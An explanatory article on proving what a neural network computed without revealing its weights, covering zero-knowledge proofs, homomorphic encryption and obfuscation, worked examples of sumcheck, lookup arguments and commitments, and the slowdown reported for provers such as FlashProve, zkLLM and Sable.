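# Cryptographic verification of neural network computation: zero-knowledge proofs, homomorphic encryption and obfuscation, and what they cost

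## What does it mean to prove what a neural network computes without revealing it?

Cryptographic verification of neural network computation lets someone who runs a neural network convince others of what it computed while keeping part of the computation secret. The secret is usually the network's weights, the numbers (often billions) learned in training that determine how the network behaves. Sometimes it is the input. Researchers have proposed three tools: zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a result is correct; fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets a computer work on data it cannot read; and program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it but cannot see how it works. All three slow the computation, and the size of the slowdown largely determines which are practical.

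Suppose a company sells access to a large language model and keeps the weights secret. A customer pays for the large model and gets a fluent reply, but nothing in the reply shows which model wrote it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the company could have saved money by using a smaller model, or the same model with less precise numbers. The customer can be deceived even if the company is honest. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a routing service that secretly swaps in another model to cut costs, and an attacker who tampers with the reply on its way out. Outside evaluators have a related problem, because their results may no longer hold if the developer changes the model after they test it. This concern came up at a verification workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI describes in *AViD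 Workshop 2026*.

The customer can't check a reply by rerunning the model, because the company would refuse to share the weights and most customers lack the hardware anyway. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes an alternative, Anthropic's prototype FlashProve. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights, and each reply then comes with a proof that those weights produced it, which reveals nothing about the weights themselves.

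### The computation behind an answer

A forward pass is a single run of an input through a network. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The computation alternates between two kinds of step.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. With weights 0.52 and −0.31 and inputs 1.2 and 0.7, the output is 0.52 × 1.2 − 0.31 × 0.7 = 0.407. The network then applies a non-linear function, which no matrix multiplication can express. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, GELU is a smoother version of ReLU, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Without such functions, any number of linear layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. Language models also use attention,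 which lets one token draw on others and multiplies computed values by each other as well as by fixed weights.

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. For a model with 7 billion weights reading 2,048 tokens, Xia and colleagues estimate that this takes around 10 trillion multiplications and additions. A proof has to account for all of them and for the non-linear steps.

Ordinary AI chips do this arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a few significant digits and rounds off the rest. Rounding makes the result depend on details such as the order in which the chip adds numbers, so two runs of the same computation can differ slightly even if nobody cheats. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly. Proof systems, however, work with equations that either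 hold or fail, and they need a different kind of number.

The usual first step is quantisation, which replaces the floating-point numbers with small integers. Multiplying the numbers in the example by ten and rounding gives weights of 5 and −3 and inputs of 12 and 7. The weighted sum is 5 × 12 − 3 × 7 = 39. Because the weights and inputs were both multiplied by ten, the sum must be divided by 100, which gives 0.39, close to the original 0.407. A finer scale reduces the error. Xia and colleagues cite work in which 12-bit integers, which can take 4,096 values, closely preserved the output of small language models. At any scale, the proof applies to the quantised network, so if the provider serves a floating-point version, the customer has a proof about a slightly different model.

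The second step moves the integers into a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which addition, multiplication and division are all exact. The integers modulo a prime form such a field. With the prime 97, counting returns to 0 after 96, as on a clock. The weight −3 becomes 94, because 94 + 3 = 97. The products are 5 × 12 = 60 and 94 × 7 = 658, and 658 leaves a remainder of 76 when divided by 97. The sum, 60 + 76 = 136, leaves a remainder of 39, the same answer as before.

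The agreement holds only while the true values stay in range. If the second weight were 3 instead of −3, the sum would be 81, which stands for −16 in a field where 94 stands for −3. Real systems avoid this by using much larger fields, whose elements take 31 to 64 bits in some designs and about 256 in others.

Linear layers are easy to express in field arithmetic because they use only multiplication and addition. Non-linear functions are harder because a finite field has no natural order, so "replace negative numbers with zero" has no meaning until someone specifies which half of the field's elements count as negative. Rounding is also awkward. For example, 39 ÷ 10 should round to 4, but exact division modulo 97 gives 33, because 33 × 10 = 330, which leaves a remainder of 39 when divided by 97. Provers therefore handle non-linear steps separately, mostly with lookup arguments, which check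 the values against a fixed table.

### Fingerprints and proofs

In a proof, the prover runs a computation and tries to convince the verifier that the result is correct, and the verifier checks the proof. In the example, the company is the prover and the customer is the verifier, though an auditor or a regulator could check the proof instead.

Before any questions arrive, the company publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. A commitment must be binding, meaning the company cannot later find different weights with the same fingerprint, and hiding, meaning nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights. One common construction cuts the data into pieces and computes a hash of each, a short string that changes unpredictably if the piece changes at all. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. To open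 the commitment at one place, the prover supplies a value and the hashes on the path from it to the top, and the verifier recomputes the path. Showing the value openly would reveal part of the secret, so zero-knowledge systems add randomness or further proofs to conceal it. FlashProve's fingerprint of a model with 400 billion weights is a 6.5-megabyte download, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

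With the fingerprint *C* in public, the company can make a precise claim about a question *x* and an answer *y*:

*I know weights W that match C, and the network with weights W turns x into y.*

To build the proof, the company uses *W* and every intermediate value of the forward pass. Cryptographers call these secret values the witness, and the customer never receives them.

A proof system for such claims needs three properties, and *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives their standard definitions. Completeness means an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. Soundness means a dishonest prover cannot get a false claim accepted, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

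A textbook example shows how all three properties can hold at once. A prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The verifier holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who sees the colours always answers correctly. If the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and would get twenty rounds right less than once in a million attempts. The verifier never learns which ball is red. They already knew whether they had swapped the balls each time, so they could have written out every question and correct answer alone. The formal definition builds on this observation. A proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the secret could produce a transcript that nobody can tell from a real one.

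The ball game needs many rounds of conversation, which would suit a busy online service poorly. A zkSNARK, the kind of zero-knowledge proof that FlashProve uses, is a single message that is short relative to the computation and quick to check. The FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with no access to the weights. Because the proof is a single message, its soundness depends on assumptions about which mathematical problems a cheating prover can solve in practice, but not on trust in the company or the maker of its chips.

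### Correct results, hidden inputs and hidden programs

The term "zero-knowledge" refers only to what the verifier doesn't learn. The prover usually sees everything, including the customer's question, because it has to run the model on that question before it can prove anything. If a customer sends medical records to a provider that uses zero-knowledge proofs, the customer gets good evidence about the model, but the provider still sees the records.

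FHE keeps the customer's question and answer private from the provider. The customer encrypts the question and keeps the key. The provider applies the network to the encrypted question and returns an encrypted answer, which only the customer can read. If Enc and Dec are encryption and decryption, the provider has an operation Eval such that Dec(Eval(*f*, Enc(*x*))) = *f*(*x*) for the function *f* it wants to compute. In practice, each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted data, and the scheme has to keep that noise under control. But FHE alone gives the customer no evidence that the provider used the right *f*. A provider could run a smaller, cheaper model on the encrypted question, and the customer would decrypt a fluent answer from the wrong network. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) similarly criticizes earlier methods that kept inputs private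 because they gave the public no proof that the computation was correct.

With obfuscation, the company gives the customer a scrambled version of the model to run on their own machine. The customer's question never leaves that machine, and theXweights stay unreadable. The customer can still copy the file, as Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, acknowledges in Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*. Showing that the file contains the advertised model would also take a separate proof. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the strongest general form that cryptographers know how to build, is still far too slow to use.

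| Tool | Who holds the weights | Who sees the input | Who sees the output | What the tool proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Provider | Provider and customer | Provider and customer | The committed weights turn this input into this output |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Provider | Customer only | Customer only | Nothing by itself |
| Program obfuscation | Customer, in unreadable form | Customer only | Customer only | Nothing by itself |

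The table shows the simplest arrangement of each tool, but others exist. For example, a provider can commit to the input and output as well as the weights, so that an outside auditor can check the proof without reading the conversation.

### Slowdown

Papers on these tools report speed in many units, such as seconds per proof, tokens per minute or operations per second. In October 2025 Buterin asked researchers to state a ratio instead: "time to compute in-cryptography vs time to compute raw", in the wording that appears in Coinpedia's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes New Way to Measure Ethereum’s Crypto Performance*. That ratio is the slowdown, or overhead:

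slowdown = cost of the computation under cryptography ÷ cost of the same computation done plainly

The ratio is practical because developers usually know how long a program takes to run and can use it to estimate the proving time. If a plain forward pass takes 0.2 seconds and the slowdown is 300, the proof takes a minute. Buterin granted in the same post, which PANews' *Vitalik called on ZK and FHE developers to display overhead* (2025) gives at greater length, that the ratio still depends somewhat on hardware, because plain and cryptographic computations use memory and parallel processing differently. For neural networks this dependence is substantial, and most of it comes from the denominator, the time the plain computation takes.

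Load is one reason the slowdown varies. To produce tokens, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) has to fetch the model's weights from memory. A server that handles many requests in one batch fetches the weights once for the whole batch, so a busier plain server uses less GPU time per token, and the slowdown rises even though the prover has not changed. FlashProve's developers compared it with the same model running without proofs on eight H100 GPUs under vLLM, a common program for serving language models. Pogorelec puts the overhead per GPU at about 72 times across their runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The prover handled about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so the plain server must have handled roughly 7,900 tokens a second per GPU in the first comparison and 10,300 in the second.

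Those figures count GPU time. Comparing the output of the one-GPU prover with that of the whole eight-GPU server would give a ratio eight times as large, about 580 instead of 72. Both ratios are correct, but only the one based on GPU time is much use for estimating the bill. Energy use would give a third ratio, because chips draw different amounts of power on different work.

The slowdown from proving also depends on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating text. A network can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but the standard method of generation runs the model once for each new token, in order (vLLM, 2026). For a single user, that leaves much of the GPU idle. A prover that starts once the answer is complete can work on all the tokens together. Its slowdown therefore looks modest compared with generation for one user, and much worse compared with prompt processing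 or a busy server. DeepProve, which proves whole generated answers, has a reported slowdown of 24 to about 1,000 times.

Finally, the proving time and the plain computation time in an overhead ratio have to cover the same work. Xia and colleagues measured zkLLM, an earlier prover for language models, on a 7-billion-weight model. Proving one layer took 33.6 seconds for a 1,024-token prompt and 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens, which they report as 341 and 249 times the plain computation. The ratio fell with length because the plain time nearly doubled while the proving time rose by only 42%. But these figures imply plain times of about 0.10 and 0.19 seconds, which are far too long for one layer. At the speed Nvidia quotes for the A100 GPU used in the test, one layer needs about 0.003 seconds for the longer prompt, and all 32 layers need about 0.09 seconds. The published ratios therefore probably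 divide the time to prove one layer by the time to run the entire network. If so, proving all 32 layers would take roughly 8,000 to 11,000 times as long as the plain run.

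## How does a zero-knowledge proof of a forward pass work?

The company commits to its weights once, when it releases the model. For each request it then runs the quantised model, records the witness, and proves that the recorded numbers are consistent with the network's operations. The proof relies mainly on a protocol called sumcheck for the matrix multiplications and on lookup arguments for the steps that go beyond multiplying and adding. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses both techniques in its prover for whole generated answers, and Xia and colleagues found that most open-source provers that can handle large language models also rely on sumcheck.

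### The commitment and the witness

The proof's final checks require weighted sums of all the weights in a matrix, with coefficients chosen by the verifier. A plain hash tree would only let the company open individual weights, so cryptographers use a polynomial commitment. It treats the list of weights as a polynomial, and the company can later open the polynomial's value at any point the verifier chooses.

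The witness for a request contains the inputs and outputs of every layer, every attention probability and every rounded result. The company can produce it with a single pass over the prompt and the finished answer, without repeating the token-by-token process of generation. The pass gives the same numbers as generation did because what a language model computes at one token never depends on later tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover of the same name that uses this property. It proves the single pass and then proves, at each position, that the next token was the right one to pick. Gailly and colleagues used a similar approach, because encoding the generation process itself would need either a set of equations that grows with the square of the text's length or a compute-heavy simulation of computer memory.

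Before the verifier chooses any random numbers, the company must commit to the parts of the witness that the proof will refer to later.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

The examples here use integers modulo 101. Let *W* be a matrix of weights, *X* the inputs to a linear layer, and *Y* the product that the prover claims, with each inner bracket showing one row:

W = [[2, 3], [5, 7]]  X = [[1, 4], [6, 2]]  Y = [[20, 14], [47, 34]]

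The obvious way to check *Y* is to multiply *W* by *X* again. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper way. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *Yr* with *W*(*Xr*). Suppose *r* = (1, 10). Then

Xr = (1 + 40, 6 + 20) = (41, 26)

W(Xr) = (82 + 78, 205 + 182) = (160, 387) = (59, 84) modulo 101

Yr = (20 + 140, 47 + 340) = (160, 387) = (59, 84) modulo 101

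The two sides agree. If the prover had changed the 20 to 21, *Yr* would be (60, 84), and the verifier would reject.

The verifier saves work by multiplying a matrix by a vector three times instead of multiplying two matrices together. For *n* × *n* matrices, this takes 3*n*² multiplications, while the full product takes *n*³ by the usual method. With *n* = 4,096, a realistic width for a language model, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

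An error can still pass this check. A prover who knew that the vector would be (1, 10) could change 20 to 21 and 14 to 24. The first entry of *Yr* would then be 21 + 240 = 261, which is again 59 modulo 101. If the verifier picks the second number of the vector at random after the prover has fixed *Y*, at most one of the 101 possible choices lets any given error through. This is why the prover must make commitments before the random choices are made. Real systems also draw those choices from fields so large that the chance of missing an error is negligible in practice.

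*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies a related trick to a version of the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-V3. Wang multiplies the entries of *Y* by successive powers of one random number and adds them up, which turns the matrix equation into a single equation between two numbers. For an *a* × *n* matrix times an *n* × *b* matrix, this reduces the number of constraints from roughly *anb* to *an* + *nb*. The prover can also prove the part about the weights once and reuse that proof for later requests.

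Freivalds' check alone is not enough, because the customer would have to read *W*, *X* and *Y* in full, and both *W* and the inputs to the middle layers are secret. The customer needs a check that reduces to verifying only a few numbers.

### Sumcheck

The top-left entry of *Y* is 2 × 1 + 3 × 6 = 20. To prove it by sumcheck, the prover draws a straight line through the two weights and another through the two inputs:

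a(x) = 2 + x, so a(0) = 2 and a(1) = 3

b(x) = 1 + 5x, so b(0) = 1 and b(1) = 6

Their product is g(x) = (2 + x)(1 + 5x) = 2 + 11x + 5x². The claim that the entry equals 20 is now the claim that g(0) + g(1) = 20.

The prover sends the three coefficients 2, 11 and 5. The verifier computes g(0) = 2 and g(1) = 18 and checks that they add up to 20. But the prover could have made up a polynomial with the right total, so the verifier picks a random challenge, say 10, and computes g(10) = 2 + 110 + 500 = 612, which is 6 modulo 101. The verifier must then confirm that a(10) × b(10) also equals 6 modulo 101. The true values are a(10) = 12 and b(10) = 51, and 12 × 51 = 612, so the claim holds. This procedure reduces a claim about two products to a claim about one value of each line, which the prover can prove by opening a commitment.

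Suppose the prover insists that the entry is 21. It can send 2 + 12x + 5x², which passes the first test because 2 + 19 = 21. But the polynomial then fails at the challenge point, where it equals 16 and a(10) × b(10) is still 6. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so any quadratic the prover sends to support a false entry will pass for at most two of the 101 possible challenges.

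Longer sums need more rounds. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) gives the general form. The prover claims that

H = Σ f(x₁, …, xᵥ), with each x equal to 0 or 1,

which is a sum of 2ᵛ terms. In round *j* the prover fixes the earlier variables at the verifier's previous challenges, leaves variable *j* free, adds up over all the later ones, and sends the result as a polynomial in one variable:

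gⱼ(t) = Σ f(r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁, t, xⱼ₊₁, …, xᵥ)

The verifier checks that gⱼ(0) + gⱼ(1) equals gⱼ₋₁(rⱼ₋₁) (or *H* in the first round), then sends a new random challenge rⱼ. After *v* rounds, the verifier only has to check that f(r₁, …, rᵥ) equals gᵥ(rᵥ).

If *f* has degree at most *d* in each variable, a false claim passes with probability at most *vd* divided by the number of elements in the field. An entry that sums 4,096 products takes 12 rounds of degree 2, so the bound is 24/101 in the toy field, which is far too high for security. Solberg draws sumcheck challenges from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, where the bound for the same sum is about 2⁻¹¹⁹.

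With more than two entries, the straight line becomes a multilinear extension, the unique polynomial that matches a list of numbers at the 0-and-1 points and contains no variable to a power above one. Its value at any other point is a weighted sum of the whole list:

f̃(r) = Σ f(x) · eq(r, x), where eq(r, x) = Π (rⱼxⱼ + (1 − rⱼ)(1 − xⱼ))

This is the kind of weighted sum that a polynomial commitment lets the prover open.

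Running a separate sumcheck for every entry of *Y* would throw away the saving. Instead the verifier picks a random row position *r* and a random column position *s*, in general lying between the real rows and columns, and the prover shows that

Ỹ(r, s) = Σₖ W̃(r, k) · X̃(k, s)

The left side mixes every entry of *Y* with random weights, much as Freivalds mixed the columns. The prover collapses *W* to a single row and *X* to a single column, then runs the sumcheck over *k* alone. The prover's work is therefore proportional to the number of entries in the matrices, and it doesn't have to repeat the multiplication inside the proof.

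The collapsing step takes most of that time. Qu, Sun and colleagues report in *zkGPT* that the standard method often needs about four field multiplications per entry. Quantised entries take few distinct values, and many are zeros that only pad a matrix to a convenient size. By skipping the zeros and computing the common products in advance, they reduced the main work to about one field addition per entry. They estimate that this cuts the work by nearly a factor of ten.

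### From the output back to the input

The sumcheck for a layer leaves the verifier with two claims to check, one about the extension of *W* and one about the extension of *X*. The prover can prove the claim about *W* later by opening the weight commitment. Since *X* is the output of the previous layer, the prover can use the claim about *X* to start the sumcheck for that layer.

The GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, links the layers by working backwards. It turns a claim about the output into a claim about the last layer's input, then into one about the input of the layer before that, and so on back to the prompt, which the customer already has. An error at any layer leaves a false claim about the layer before it, except with small probability, and the verifier discovers it by checking the final claim against the prompt.

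Many layers add their input to their output, which is called a residual connection. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a prover for audits of trained language models, handles these with almost no extra work. The extension of a sum is the sum of the extensions, so the verifier can split the claim in two and continue. Weights are harder to handle because each layer in the original GKR protocol reads only from the one before it, so the weights of the fortieth layer would have to be passed through the thirty-nine below. Qu and colleagues use a modified version that lets a layer read its weights directly.

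With GKR, the prover doesn't have to commit to values it can derive from others by addition and multiplication. But every layer of a language model also rounds, exponentiates and divides, and the prover has to commit to the results of those steps. In Sable, the prover commits to one or more values for nearly every rounded output, but not to the raw matrix products or attention scores. *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, a blog post by a member of the company Inference Labs, therefore overstates the savings for language models when it describes GKR as committing only to inputs and outputs.

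### Lookup arguments

For a function such as GELU, the designers write out every allowed input with its output and publish the table. The prover then shows that each pair it used is somewhere in that table. A tiny version, with inputs from −2 to 2 and outputs in tenths, has five rows:

| Input | GELU, in tenths | Input + 3 × output, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 99 |
| −1 | −2 | 94 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
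| 1 | 8 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 62 |

The last column packs each pair into one number so that a prover can't combine the input of one row with the output of another. The verifier picks the multiplier, here 3, at random after the prover has committed to its pairs.

Suppose the network applied GELU to 1, −1 and 1. The packed values are 25, 94 and 25. The prover also commits to a count for each row of the table: two for the row with input 1, one for the row with input −1, and zero for the rest. LogUp, a lookup argument by the cryptographer Ulrich Haböck, compares two sums of fractions:

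1/(Z − 25) + 1/(Z − 94) + 1/(Z − 25) = 2/(Z − 25) + 1/(Z − 94)

The left side has one fraction for each use of the function, and the right side has one for each row of the table, multiplied by its count. The verifier tests the equation at a random *Z*. With *Z* = 27, the denominators are 2 and −67, and −67 is 34 modulo 101. The inverses of 2 and 34 are 51 and 3, because 2 × 51 and 34 × 3 both equal 102, which is 1 modulo 101. Both sides come to 105, or 4 modulo 101.

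If the prover falsely claims that one of the GELU outputs for 1 was 9, that pair packs to 28, and 1/(27 − 28) is −1, or 100. The left side becomes 51 + 3 + 100 = 154, which reduces to 53. The right side, with a count of one for each of the two genuine rows, is 54. Changing the counts would make the two sides equal only by luck, because no row of the table contributes a fraction with the denominator *Z* − 28.

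The prover could get around this by using the false pair 101 times. Its fractions would then add up to 101/(*Z* − 28), which is zero modulo 101, and the false pair would drop out of the equation. LogUp is therefore sound only when the number of lookups is smaller than the prime. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for a 16,384-token text in a model with 32 billion weights, while Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, and gives each group its own set of counts.

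The verifier can't add up billions of fractions, so the prover adds them and proves that the total is correct. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, using the rule a/b + c/d = (ad + cb)/(bd), then adds the results in pairs, until one fraction remains. Each level of this tree consists of multiplications and additions, so the prover can use GKR to prove the tree like any other stack of layers.

### Rounding, softmax and normalisation

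Lookups also handle rounding. The prover supplies the rounded answer and shows that it is correct, which is much easier than expressing the division in field arithmetic. To show that 39 ÷ 10 rounds to 4, the prover computes 39 + 5 − 10 × 4 = 4 and looks up the result in a table of the numbers 0 to 9. For ordinary integers, only the correct answer gives a result in that range.

Modulo 101, the wrong answer 14 also passes, because 39 + 5 − 140 = −96, which is 5 modulo 101. The prover therefore needs another lookup to show that the answer is between 0 and 9, which leaves 4 as the only possibility. Solberg devotes much of Sable's design to bounds of this kind. In a 31-bit field, ordinary sums inside a language model come close to the prime, and a missing bound would let a cheating prover alter the computation and still pass every check. A 256-bit field leaves far more room between these sums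 and the prime.

Qu and colleagues use the same idea, which they call advice, for division and square roots, and prove each operation with a single range check. Earlier methods that imitated these operations step by step needed hundreds or thousands of relations for each.

Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, takes several lookups. Say a token has scores of 20, 14 and 17, and each point is worth 0.1 in the exponent. Sable first subtracts each score from the largest, which gives 0, 6 and 3. A table then converts these differences into exponentials, giving 1,024, 562 and 759 in units of 1/1,024. Dividing each by their total, 2,345, would give weights of about 0.44, 0.24 and 0.32, but Sable first uses the exponentials to mix the tokens' values. It then divides each number in the result by the total, using a table of reciprocals.

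The prover might lie about which score is the largest. If the largest is 20 and the prover claims it is 17, subtracting 20 from 17 gives −3, and the exponential table has no negative inputs. A claim of 25 would fail a separate check that the maximum is one of the actual scores.

Sable's exponential table covers more than eight million inputs. *zkLLMPoT* avoids a table this large by splitting the exponent into digits. For example, e⁻³⁵² equals e⁻³⁰⁰ × e⁻⁵⁰ × e⁻², so three tables of ten entries can replace one table of a thousand. Combining the results takes extra multiplications, which raise the degree of the polynomials in the sumcheck.

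Normalisation rescales each token's list of numbers by its typical size. This requires a square root, which Wang checks by comparing integers. For the list 3, 5, 1, 6, the squares add up to 71, and dividing by four gives 17 with remainder 3. Wang adds 1 to the 17 for numerical stability, and the prover must supply a whole number *R* with *R*² ≤ 18 < (*R* + 1)², which only 4 satisfies. *zkLLMPoT* instead looks up the inverse square root in a table, and needs only one lookup per list.

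Choosing the next token also requires comparisons. When the model always picks the highest-scoring token, Sable subtracts every other token's score from the winner's and proves that none of the differences is negative. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models Solberg tested, has a vocabulary of 152,064 entries, so this step alone requires about that many lookups per generated token.

### Opening the commitments

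At this stage the verifier has a set of claims about the weights and the committed parts of the witness, each giving the value of a polynomial at a random point. The prover has to show that these claims agree with the commitments.

In the sumcheck example, the claim was that the line through the weights 2 and 3 has the value 12 at the point 10. The prover can compute this value by folding the two weights together: (1 − 10) × 2 + 10 × 3 = 12. A list of four numbers folds to two and then to one, and a list of 2ⁿ numbers takes *n* folds. The prover commits to the shorter list after each fold. The verifier picks a few random places and checks that the numbers there combine correctly.

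A few random checks would normally miss a single altered weight among millions. To prevent this, the prover first encodes the list of weights with an error-correcting code. In a Reed–Solomon code, the list's numbers become the coefficients of a polynomial, and the prover evaluates the polynomial at, for instance, twice as many points. Two different lists then give encodings that disagree in more than half of the places, so random checks are likely to catch even one changed weight. Sable combines this code with a tree of hashes, and each proof opens every column of weights at 153 random places.

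Other systems, including zkLLM, commit to the data using a weighted sum of many points on an elliptic curve. Xia and colleagues tested both kinds of commitment on one transformer block. The hash-based version took about a third less proving time, but its proof was around seven times as large. The two versions also used different fields, so the commitments may not account for the whole difference.

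The company has to open the weight commitment for every proof, but the work this takes doesn't depend on the length of the text. Xia and colleagues measured this in a prover for fine-tuning. Between 64 and 2,048 tokens, the time to open the weights varied by less than 1%, while the time to open the intermediate values grew almost ninefold.

### Making the proof a single message

Everything so far assumes a verifier who sends random challenges while the prover waits. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces that verifier with a hash function. Whenever the protocol requires a challenge, the prover hashes everything up to that point and uses the result. In the sumcheck example, the prover would hash the commitments, the question, the answer and the coefficients 2, 11 and 5 to get the challenge. Changing a coefficient afterwards would change the challenge, so the prover can't choose its polynomial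 to suit a challenge it already knows. The customer recomputes all the hashes when checking the proof. A Sable proof contains about a million challenges.

This gives a cheating prover some advantage, because it can keep changing its messages until the hash gives a favorable challenge, whereas a live verifier would catch a bad guess immediately. Making *Q* attempts multiplies the prover's chance of success by at most *Q*. Solberg puts the error of the interactive version of Sable at 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, so 2⁶⁰ attempts would succeed with probability at most about 2⁻⁴³, or one in nine trillion.

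Some zero-knowledge methods for neural networks don't allow this step. Qu and colleagues compare their work with systems based on vector oblivious linear evaluation, which require the prover and verifier to exchange gigabytes of data live. Their own proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is a 101-kilobyte file that anyone can check later.

### Hiding the weights

None of the steps above keeps the weights secret. Even if the prover publishes only a hash of the weights, the proof itself can reveal them. In the sumcheck example, a customer who knew the inputs 1 and 6 could work out the weights from the prover's message. g(0) = 2 is the first weight times 1, and g(1) = 18 is the second weight times 6, so the weights must be 2 and 3.

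Real proofs also leak, but more slowly. Solberg built Sable without zero knowledge and calculated how long it would take to extract a model from it. Each proof reveals four encoded values at each of 153 random places, out of about four million in each column of weights. Because of the error-correcting code, any half of the encoded values is enough to reconstruct the whole column. After about 19,000 proofs, a customer would expect to hold that half and could then recover every weight by solving linear equations. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

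To stop the leak, the prover adds randomness in two places. Before a sumcheck, it commits to a random polynomial *s* and states the sum of its values. The verifier picks a random number *c*, and the two run the sumcheck on *f* + *cs*. The messages then look random, but the verifier can still use the totals to detect a false claim about *f*. The prover also mixes random numbers into the weights before encoding them. As long as it opens fewer positions in the encoding than the number of random numbers it added, the opened values reveal nothing about the weights. This protection eventually runs out, and according to Solberg, FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests.

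Secrecy adds little to the prover's work. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct, adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs of this kind with about 3% more work by the prover. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from proving that the computation is correct, so a company that doesn't need secrecy would save little computation by leaving it out.

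In most of these systems the customer still learns the network's architecture (the number, size and order of its layers), because the verifier follows the proof layer by layer. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hides the architecture as well. Its prover makes a second proof that the layer-by-layer proof is valid, and sends only the second proof. For *M* operations on *n* × *n* matrices, the prover's work grows in proportion to *Mn*², while proof size and checking time grow only with the logarithm of *Mn*.

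### Why the prover is still slow

In theory, the sumcheck protocol can prove a linear layer with far less work than computing the layer takes. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix by the inputs for 2,048 tokens takes about 34 billion multiplications. The sumcheck prover works through the entries of the weight, input and output matrices, which number about 34 million in total. The prover also has other work to do, without which proofs would add very little to the computation needed to run the model.

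But the prover's operations take much more computation than the ones they replace. AI chips have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in bulk. An element of a large field is about 256 bits wide, so a chip that works with 32-bit pieces needs dozens of small multiplications to multiply two of them. Xia and colleagues note that until very recently provers did not use the special circuits at all. Sable's 31-bit field suits the hardware much better, but its random challenges have to come from the much larger field that keeps the soundness error small. Once the prover combines its data with a challenge, it has to work with numbers four times as wide.

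The non-linear steps have no such shortcut. Rounding a number takes almost no compute on an ordinary chip, but in Sable a typical rounding requires one committed value and two lookups, and each output of the layer that prepares the attention step requires three committed values. Much of the work of proving therefore goes into operations that take very little compute when the model runs normally.

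This makes the witness very large. Solberg puts the 16,384-token proof at about 600 billion committed values, nearly twenty for every weight in the model. More than half of them, about 340 billion, are attention probabilities. The model has 40 attention heads in each of its 64 layers, and for every token, each head computes one probability for that token and one for each earlier token. This part of the witness therefore grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

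The prover then has to encode and hash all those values, or turn them into points on a curve. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement in which a high-end server processor took 463 seconds to commit to and prove a single polynomial with 2²⁸ (about 270 million) coefficients. A long text produces more than two thousand times as many values. These values don't fit in a GPU's memory, so Sable goes through the model twice, one layer at a time, and recomputes those it has no room to keep.

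The slowest stage varies with the prover and the length of the prompt. When Xia and colleagues timed the stages of zkLLM, opening the commitments took the most time for a 1,024-token prompt, at 36% of the total. At 2,048 tokens, producing the witness took the most, at 44%. In a different prover, on a single transformer block, sumchecks took more than 80% of the time and commitments almost none. Speeding up one stage may therefore help one prover a lot and another very little.

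## How much slower is proving a model than running it?

With FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, proving what a large language model computed takes about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model on a busy server. In 2024 the slowdown was in the thousands. An estimate from operation counts gives about 2,200 times for zkLLM, the first prover to handle a model with 13 billion weights.

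### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Constantin quotes Anthropic's description of the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing step picks one of them for each token. The chosen expert runs alongside a shared one that every token uses. As a result, each token passes through only about 17 billion of the weights.

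*17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese press report based on the technical paper, gives the most detailed account of the tests. With one H100 and 24 processor cores, the prover handled 24 requests together in about 223 seconds. Each request had a window of 1,024 tokens, so the rate was 24 × 1,024 ÷ 223, or about 110 tokens a second. The team aimed for 128-bit security, which means forging a proof should take around 2¹²⁸ operations.

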